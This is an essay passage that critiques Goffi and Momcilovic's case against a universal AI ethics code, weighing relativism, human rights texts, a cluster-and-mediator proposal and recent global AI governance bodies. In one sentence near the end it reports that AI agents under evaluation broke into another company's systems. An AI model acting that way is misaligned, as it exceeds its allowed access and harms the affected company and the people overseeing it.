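His other main example is human control. Goffi and Momcilovic argue that belief in people's ability to keep AI under control is cultural. They trace it to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which ranks living things with humans at the top. In Shinto, Buddhism, Confucianism, animism and many indigenous traditions, they write, humans are "cogs of a larger ecosystem", in which they should seek harmony.

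Some thinkers outside the West also ranked humans above other living things. In the third century BC, the Confucian thinker Xunzi ranked water and fire below plants, plants below animals, and animals below humans, whom he called the noblest because they have a sense of duty. Ibn Khaldun described a similar ascent from minerals to humans in fourteenth-century North Africa.

The argument also treats three separate beliefs as one: that humans can control AI, that they are entitled to rule over nature, and that a person should oversee machines that make decisions about people. Someone can reject the first two and hold the third. For example, a farmer whom a program has refused a loan can want a human to answer for the refusal without thinking she is superior to nature. If humans do belong to a web of mutual obligations, that seems a further reason for them to supervise what they build.

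There is also some evidence that the demand is not only Western. Gwagwa and colleagues, one of whom attended, report that participants in AI workshops held in Ghana and Tunisia by UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, called for human control of technology. People who go to UN workshops are not a representative sample of Africans, but the eight Chinese principles of 2019 also require AI to be secure and controllable and to respect privacy.

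### The appeal to human rights

Goffi and Momcilovic appeal to human rights in their legal argument that a single Western code would break commitments states have already made. Article 22 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) entitles everyone to the "social and cultural rights indispensable for his dignity". Article 4 of the 2001 UNESCO declaration makes the defence of cultural diversity an imperative and also ties it to human dignity. Goffi and Momcilovic add that imposing one culture's norms may endanger peace.

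The texts don't fully support their argument. Article 22 gives its rights to individuals, so it protects a person who wants to leave a tradition as much as one who wants to keep it. They also leave out a later passage of Article 4, under which "no one may invoke cultural diversity to infringe upon human rights" guaranteed by international law, so the states that called diversity an imperative put human rights above it.

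The two authors are also inconsistent, because they rely on universal norms to reject universal norms. If no value is universal, respect for cultural diversity is not universal either, and a government that has never valued it does nothing wrong by its own standards when it exports its code of ethics.

Goffi's best reply is that agreeing on a procedure is different from imposing moral values. Two neighbours of different religions can promise not to convert each other by force without agreeing about God. In the same way, states may have promised to respect one another's cultures without sharing a morality, and Goffi can hold them to that promise. This explains how a sceptic about universal values can quote the UN Charter. But the promise has moral content, and Goffi and Momcilovic call mutual respect "nonnegotiable" rather than treating it as a bargain that states may drop when it stops suiting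 them. Mutual respect is then in effect a universal value, and their remaining disagreement with universalists is about how many other universal values there are.

If consent makes a norm legitimate, an opponent of Goffi's critique can cite UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its General Conference adopted in November 2021 on behalf of 193 member states. The introduction to Corrigan and colleagues' collection describes it as the first globally accepted instrument of its kind. The United States had no vote because it had left UNESCO in 2018.

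Yilma reports that six of the 24 experts who drafted the Recommendation were African. One of them, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, writes that the group added a clause on living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" to reflect Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Yilma is unimpressed by the clause because it does not indicate how it would change a system's design. UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as "multicultural and evolving".

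Goffi reasonably doubts that UNESCO's diplomats speak for their peoples, since many governments are unelected and some persecute minorities they claim to represent. But his legal argument depends on a 2001 declaration adopted by diplomats in the same body, UNESCO's General Conference. He can't treat that vote as binding and dismiss their vote for the Recommendation twenty years later as empty conformism. His paper with Momcilovic, submitted eight months after the Recommendation was adopted, cites only a preliminary report from 2020 and does not discuss the adopted text.

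### A middle way

In the 2023 chapter, Goffi rejects both relativism, which he describes as the view that all ethical standpoints are equal, and universalism, for its "tyrannical, not to say colonial, potential". He places respect for "particularisms", the distinct outlook of each culture, between them. But he also writes that each culture should be entitled to its own code, which would protect its interests. In the 2021 paper, he asked readers to accept the diversity of ethical views "without value judgement" and without ranking values. It is hard to see how this differs from treating all standpoints as equal.

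Suppose a government adopts, as an expression of national culture, a code that lets police software score citizens by ethnicity. Goffi could condemn the code only by appealing to a standard that applies across cultures. If he doesn't condemn it, he is a relativist about everything except relations between cultures, because his duty of respect limits what one culture may do to another but doesn't protect people from their own. The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised this position in *Morality* (1972) because its defenders say that right and wrong are relative to a society, then call it wrong, in a non-relative sense, to interfere with other societies.

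Disagreement within a culture adds to the problem. Goffi and Momcilovic write that ordinary people in cultures "based on spiritual hierarchy such as Confucianism or Islam" do not question the decisions of legitimate authorities. This is wrong. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, defended the overthrow of a tyrant, and Muslim jurists have disagreed with rulers and with one another for more than a millennium. Large crowds protested against their governments in Tunis and Cairo in 2011 and in Seoul in 2016. Limiting the claim to "legitimate" authorities doesn't make it true, because people often disagree about whether an authority is legitimate. The claim also conflicts with Goffi's demand, a year earlier, that the grassroots and not diplomats decide what AI should do to their societies.

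African traditions also have internal critics. The University of Cape Town reports on a 2025 paper in which Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue, from an African feminist standpoint, that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu may marginalize some people. If "each culture" is entitled to its own code, the people who already hold power would most likely write it.

Coeckelbergh describes a middle way that handles such cases better, the ethical pluralism of Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro. Pluralists hold that cultures can share some core values but interpret and practise them differently. They look for common ground through dialogue, in which each side may criticise the other, rather than fixing it beforehand. Coeckelbergh shares much of Goffi's diagnosis, including the complaint that AI ethics puts humans at the centre of everything, but insists that cultural difference is no excuse for giving up on a global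 ethics. Goffi and Momcilovic come close to this position when they accept that intercultural debate can produce "common ethical standards", although they expect those standards to be local at first.

Coeckelbergh also considers a less hopeful route. States that fear an uncontrolled AI race might agree on minimal rules out of self-interest, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people accept a government to escape violence. They would not need a shared morality to do so. This matters for Goffi's argument because a universal code might then be possible and worth having even if no values were universal.

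Younas objects that relativists treat cultures as sealed containers of values, while universalists treat them as obstacles. Younas thinks values develop through exchange between cultures, so that fairness, for example, might draw on Confucian harmony, indigenous reciprocity and Western theories of distribution. This account is little help when one party to the exchange is much stronger, which is Goffi's main worry. But it does expose a difficulty in his advice that Africans develop their own perspective "as independently as possible from Western influences", because he supports that advice with the work of non-African thinkers such as Piaget, Durkheim, Vygotsky and Dewey.

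Several scholars who share Goffi's complaint still want a common framework, including Saïda Belouali, his co-author in 2021. Brahmi, Belouali and colleagues (2023) proposed a universal reference framework in *Vers un référentiel universel pour un usage éthique de l'intelligence artificielle*. They compared codes from eleven sources, including China, the United Arab Emirates, UNESCO and the big American technology companies, and sorted 31 principles into six categories using a statistical method that groups items which tend to occur together. They acknowledge that values are relative and that the universality of a code is open to question, so this is only a partial reversal. Their method compares the names of principles, so it can't show that people mean the same by them. The sample also includes no African state, although four of the five authors work in Morocco. Belouali has since led UNESCO's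 assessment of Morocco's readiness for ethical AI, according to IndiaAI's *UNESCO's AI ethics*.

In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) criticizes Western dominance as strongly as Goffi does. She finds that the relational values of Ubuntu, the Mapuche in South America and the Māori are largely missing from mainstream AI ethics. But she proposes a plural global framework, built through "Two-Eyed Seeing", which combines indigenous and Western knowledge.

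Gwagwa and colleagues call the search for universal principles unhealthy as long as it excludes billions of people, and they propose Ubuntu as a way to put such principles into practice fairly. Gwagwa had already written in 2019 that ethical AI needs both universal human values and attention to Africa's history. Goffi replied in his 2023 chapter that anyone who asks for both will "inevitably" reach a dead end, and that Africa must free itself from Western universalism. He did not explain why an African scholar who endorses universal values should be considered still under Western influence.

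## Regional standards and a neutral mediator in place of a universal code

Someone who thinks that some values are universal could still accept Goffi's practical argument that imposed norms backfire. Companies that find the norms confusing or costly will evade them, and rising powers that see them as serving Western interests will reject them. Goffi mentions India, the Middle East and Latin America, but his main example is China, which he doubts will accept Western rules once it leads the field. Goffi and Momcilovic fear that this could lead to "risky deregulation" or even violence.

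The evidence about China consists of two events from 2021. In March, Chinese and American diplomats quarrelled publicly in Anchorage, and in July Xi Jinping declared that China would never let a foreign force bully or subjugate it. Neither event was about AI, but they show that the Chinese government resents being lectured, which is some reason to expect that it would resent being lectured about AI ethics. However, China and the United States already have many other disputes, such as those over Taiwan and access to advanced chips, and a code of ethics seems unlikely to add much to the tension.

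Goffi was right that China would not leave the writing of norms to the West. He expected it to object that Western rules do not fit its values, but it has mostly responded by proposing a universal code of its own. In July 2025 it released a global plan at its annual AI conference, and the text in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind".

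The argument about evasion also works against Goffi's proposed remedy. A company can move to escape strict rules only if the rules differ from place to place, as they would under regional standards.

### From culture to human security

Goffi and Momcilovic connect culture with conflict through the idea of human security, which the United Nations Development Programme made popular in 1994. It means the security of people rather than of states, and its usual summary is freedom from fear and freedom from want. Their reasoning is roughly this:

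1. People need their cultural rights in order to live in dignity.
2. They cannot be free from fear and want without those rights.
3. So an attack on a culture is an attack on human security, and through it on freedom and dignity.
4. A single Western code for AI would attack other cultures.
5. So it would endanger human security and, in the end, international peace.

The two authors support the first two claims with texts that states have agreed to, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. Their support for the third is much weaker. A 2003 report by the Commission on Human Security, an independent body, included cultural systems among the things that give people "the building blocks of survival, livelihood and dignity". From this they conclude that "any infringement to culture is an infringement to security". But the commission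 counted only severe and widespread threats to the "vital core" of people's lives as threats to security. That might include a ban on a people's language, but almost certainly not a list of voluntary principles.

Goffi and Momcilovic assert the rest without support. They write that people can experience imposed norms as a form of violence, but they name no community that has experienced an AI guideline that way. In the last claim, they also move from the security of persons to peace between states, although a government can persecute its own people for decades while staying at peace with its neighbours. Human security is also of little use as a source of legal duties. They quote the UN General Assembly's 2012 resolution on the subject but omit its clause stating that the notion creates no additional legal obligations for states.

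### The proposal

Goffi outlined his alternative in 2021, and he and Momcilovic added some detail the next year. It has four steps:

1. Governments and organisations give up the idea of a universal code.
2. Communities debate what they want AI to do to their societies, starting from the grassroots.
3. Willing countries form regulatory clusters, and each cluster sets standards that fit its members' beliefs, interests and perceptions.
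4. A neutral body helps the clusters talk to one another, advises them and, if necessary, helps to settle their disputes.

The two authors call this "the least bad option" and describe the clusters as a first step towards global governance, so they object only to worldwide arrangements that begin with a common code. They do not explain who would fund the neutral body, who would sit on it or whether anyone would have to obey it.

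Regional debates had already begun by then. In the January 2021 essay that Beyond the Horizon republished, Goffi pointed to GuIA.ai, a project launched in 2019 by a centre at Argentina's University of San Andrés to discuss problems particular to Latin America and the Caribbean. But GuIA.ai is a forum for researchers, and Goffi wants ordinary people to decide. His plan has no way to carry their decisions from the second step to the third. Because countries form the clusters and diplomats negotiate for countries, the people he distrusts most would end up writing the standards.

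### A chatbot between two clusters

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that explains test results to patients. The company's home cluster has a code based on individual consent, so the chatbot tells the patient first and shares nothing with her relatives unless she agrees. The company wants to sell the chatbot in a second cluster, whose code treats serious illness as a family matter. There, the relatives usually hear first and decide together what to tell the patient and which treatment to choose.

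A mediator could persuade each cluster to accept the other's accuracy tests, so the company would not have to repeat them. It could work out which code covers a patient from the first cluster who falls ill while travelling in the second. It could also suggest that the chatbot ask every patient, before any test, whether she wants to hear the results herself or leave them to her family. This would give the first cluster the consent it requires, and many patients in the second would presumably choose their families.

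This compromise fails if the second cluster insists that the family decides even when the patient objects. Suppose a 30-year-old woman asks the chatbot whether she has cancer, and her father has instructed it not to answer. The mediator can tell the company to follow the local code or leave the market, but that settles only where each code applies. The two codes conflict on whether she has a right to know, and the mediator has no third code for resolving that conflict. She could not bring the case herself, because only clusters can be parties and hers is content with the result.

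The World Trade Organization, on which Goffi and Momcilovic model their neutral body, avoids the first of these problems because all its members have signed the same agreements. When one government complains about another, the two hold consultations. If these fail, a panel decides whether the disputed measure breaks the agreements, and a complainant that wins may eventually get permission to retaliate with trade sanctions. The panel is more like a court than a mediator, and it applies a common code. Without such a code, the neutral body could offer advice and host talks but could not give rulings.

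Trade law has an exception that would help Goffi's case, though he does not mention it. WTO agreements allow a member to restrict trade to protect "public morals", and in a 2004 report on online gambling a WTO panel accepted that these can vary with a society's cultural, ethical and religious values. On the same principle, the second cluster could keep the chatbot out as long as it held its own companies to the same rule. A short agreement against discrimination, with a lot of room for local morals, may be the most workable version of the proposal, though it would still be a common code.

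The WTO was also a troubled model by the time Goffi and Momcilovic chose it. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States, which accused it of exceeding its powers, blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. A mediator for AI would need the cooperation of the United States and China, whose rivalry it is supposed to calm, and either could disable it in much the same way. The European Union, China and several other members did agree in 2020 to arbitrate appeals among themselves, which shows that a group of willing countries can keep a procedure working, but they too were applying agreements they already shared.

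### Four traditions in a few sentences

In the 2021 paper, Goffi suggests what four non-Western traditions could contribute to the clusters' codes. Drawing on Buddhism would mean formulating ethical statements "in a relational way, instead of an absolutist way", a phrase he takes from the IEEE report, and would offer a new perspective on privacy. Ubuntu would be a reminder that people are connected to one another and that privacy is collective. Shinto would make people's relation to technology more natural and rid it of the desire for control. Islam would bring in religious considerations, for example about using technology to prolong life or using self-driving cars.

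Goffi writes almost nothing else about them there. A developer could not tell from the Buddhist sketch what the chatbot may do. The Islamic sketch, which is based on an article in *Wired*, raises questions without reporting how any jurist has answered them. Goffi's source on Buddhist privacy, a chapter by the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, is more definite than Goffi's sketch. Hongladarom defends privacy even though Buddhism denies that there is a lasting self. Goffi does not sketch Confucianism, which seems the obvious place to look for a Chinese code. He also presents each tradition by what it would do for "us", meaning Western readers. That is reasonable in an essay that aims to broaden their outlook, but people inside the traditions would have to write the rules.

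He then gives two examples of change already under way: a 2019 conference in Sydney on culture and AI, and "the subsequent Treaty of Waitangi adopted by New Zealand". But the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed that treaty in 1840. Goffi seems to mean the Māori ethics guidelines for AI that Karaitiana Taiuru published in May 2020. Their title includes the treaty's name, and Goffi had cited them correctly in January. Taiuru's guidelines are not a state document, so "adopted by New Zealand" would better fit the government's Algorithm Charter of July 2020, which Goffi had cited in the same note.

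The example also shows a gap in the proposal. The Māori are a minority in a country that would probably join a Western cluster. In New Zealand they can hold the Crown to a treaty, but they would have no standing of their own in a system where only countries form clusters.

### Africa's "own seat and table"

*Teaching Ethics Applied to AI from a Cultural Standpoint* is Goffi's fullest account of how a region might begin to set its own standards. He argues that Africa "should bring its own seat and table" rather than be given a seat at someone else's, because whoever invites others to a debate has usually chosen the subject already. If Europeans frame a debate about data, for example, it will tend to start from the protection of personal information, whereas African participants might prefer to start from who profits from the data that companies collect in their countries.

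Goffi thinks education has to come first. He draws on the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky for the idea that learners build knowledge from experience and contact with other people, and on the sociologist Émile Durkheim for the idea that moral education depends on culture. He infers that teaching only imported ethics could weaken students' culture. He wants ethics taught at every level through problems from the students' surroundings, and he wants students to form their own theories instead of waiting for the West to supply them.

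This is sensible advice about teaching, and it would improve ethics courses in Paris too. But it is a slow route to regulation. Children who start school under such a programme today will not run ministries for decades, and African governments are buying AI systems now. Goffi cites a UNESCO survey in which 84% of the African countries that responded thought it important to update education and training for AI. He also cites it as evidence of a tendency he regrets, asking for help with setting standards. If he takes the governments' views on education seriously, he should do the same with their requests for help.

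In the chapter, Goffi defends "pick-and-choose" ethics, which Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, had warned against. He asks why each actor should not take whatever it finds relevant to its own case. In *AI “Ethics Shopping” and “Governance Shrinking” in Africa*, Nkwo and Adamu (2024) agree with Goffi that African AI policy largely imitates the West and should grow from the bottom up, but they see "ethics shopping" as part of the problem. They take the term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who uses it for the habit of mixing and matching principles to justify what one is already doing. They would start by nationalising data, which would at least give African states something to bargain with while their schools catch up.

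In practice, Goffi and Gwagwa disagree about whether Africans should adapt foreign rules. Gwagwa, who wants to combine universal values with local history, thinks Africans should engage with Western frameworks and change them to suit African conditions. Goffi calls that "a risky bet". *CIPIT's Ethical AI Development in Africa*, from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, is closer to Gwagwa's position, since it combines familiar principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability with Ubuntu. Goffi also admits that a single voice for Africa is as disputable as a universal code, which makes his position awkward. Most African countries would not have written a continental code, so they would have to adapt that too.

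### Drawing the clusters

Goffi and Momcilovic would let countries group themselves by religious and philosophical beliefs, political interests and shared perceptions. These criteria produce different groupings. Morocco is African, Arab and mostly Muslim, and it does much of its trade with Europe, so it might join Saudi Arabia on the basis of belief or Spain on the basis of interest. The choice would fall to governments, which would probably give the most weight to their interests.

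Under the plan, nobody represents minorities within a cluster, even though people who suffer discrimination often live in the culture that accepts it. According to Mukherjee, Goffi said in his podcast interview that historically marginalised communities should put their own values ahead of Western ones, and that what is discriminatory in one culture may be acceptable in another.

Some AI systems would also be beyond the reach of any one cluster. Local rules suit questions such as how a chatbot handles consent, because a company can change that from one country to the next. They are much less suitable for deciding how carefully a developer must test a powerful system before release, because people everywhere bear the risk if the tests are poor. The UN's scientific panel on AI made a similar point in September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into another company's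 systems. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries.

### What governments have built since

The African Union has come closest to forming a regional cluster. It had finished drafting a continental AI strategy when Nkwo and Adamu wrote, and its Executive Council endorsed it in July 2024. The strategy centres on Africa's own development and leaves national policy to the member states. Membership depends on geography, however, and Nkwo and Adamu judged Africa's national and regional efforts to be mainly a reaction to what the West was doing, so a regional cluster can also import its ethics.

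The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran, is another candidate. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* provides for coordinating governance rules and technical standards while respecting national sovereignty. But these countries share no single religion or philosophy, and their stated aims include creating "trustworthy AI systems", a phrase Goffi treats as European marketing.

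The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, is harder to classify. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

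The organisation is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, and its members look like a group of countries with shared interests. But its stated purposes are universal. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories committed themselves to the UN Charter, a "people-centered approach" and the benefit of all humanity. That approach is surprising for China if, as Goffi and Momcilovic believe, Confucian cultures see humans as cogs in a larger whole. China also invites every country to join, which would make little sense for a cluster built on a shared outlook. For now the organisation is closer to a rival common project than to a cluster, although it has hardly begun work.

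The UN has set up two bodies under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts from all regions, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, one of which includes "cultural and individual flourishing", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel supplies common evidence and leaves the rules to governments, so states with very different ethics could use its work. But it still has to win their trust, and Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility.

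The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states. It will meet again in New York in May 2027. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as a place where governments can compare their approaches, dispute them and, where appropriate, make them compatible. Goffi wants much the same from his neutral body, but he also wants it to settle disputes.

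The statements made in Geneva give Goffi some support. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay spoke of AI grounded in international human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. However, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, and Uruguay took the same approach as the European Union despite being in South America, so the division does not match the cultural clusters Goffi would draw.

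Access to AI was the theme that united the speakers. Goffi and Momcilovic wrote in 2022 that ethical debate is "a Western luxury" that some communities lack the resources for. If they are right, the countries that most need a voice may prefer computing power and training to a code of their own, and would have little reason to assign their few diplomats to building a cluster around one.
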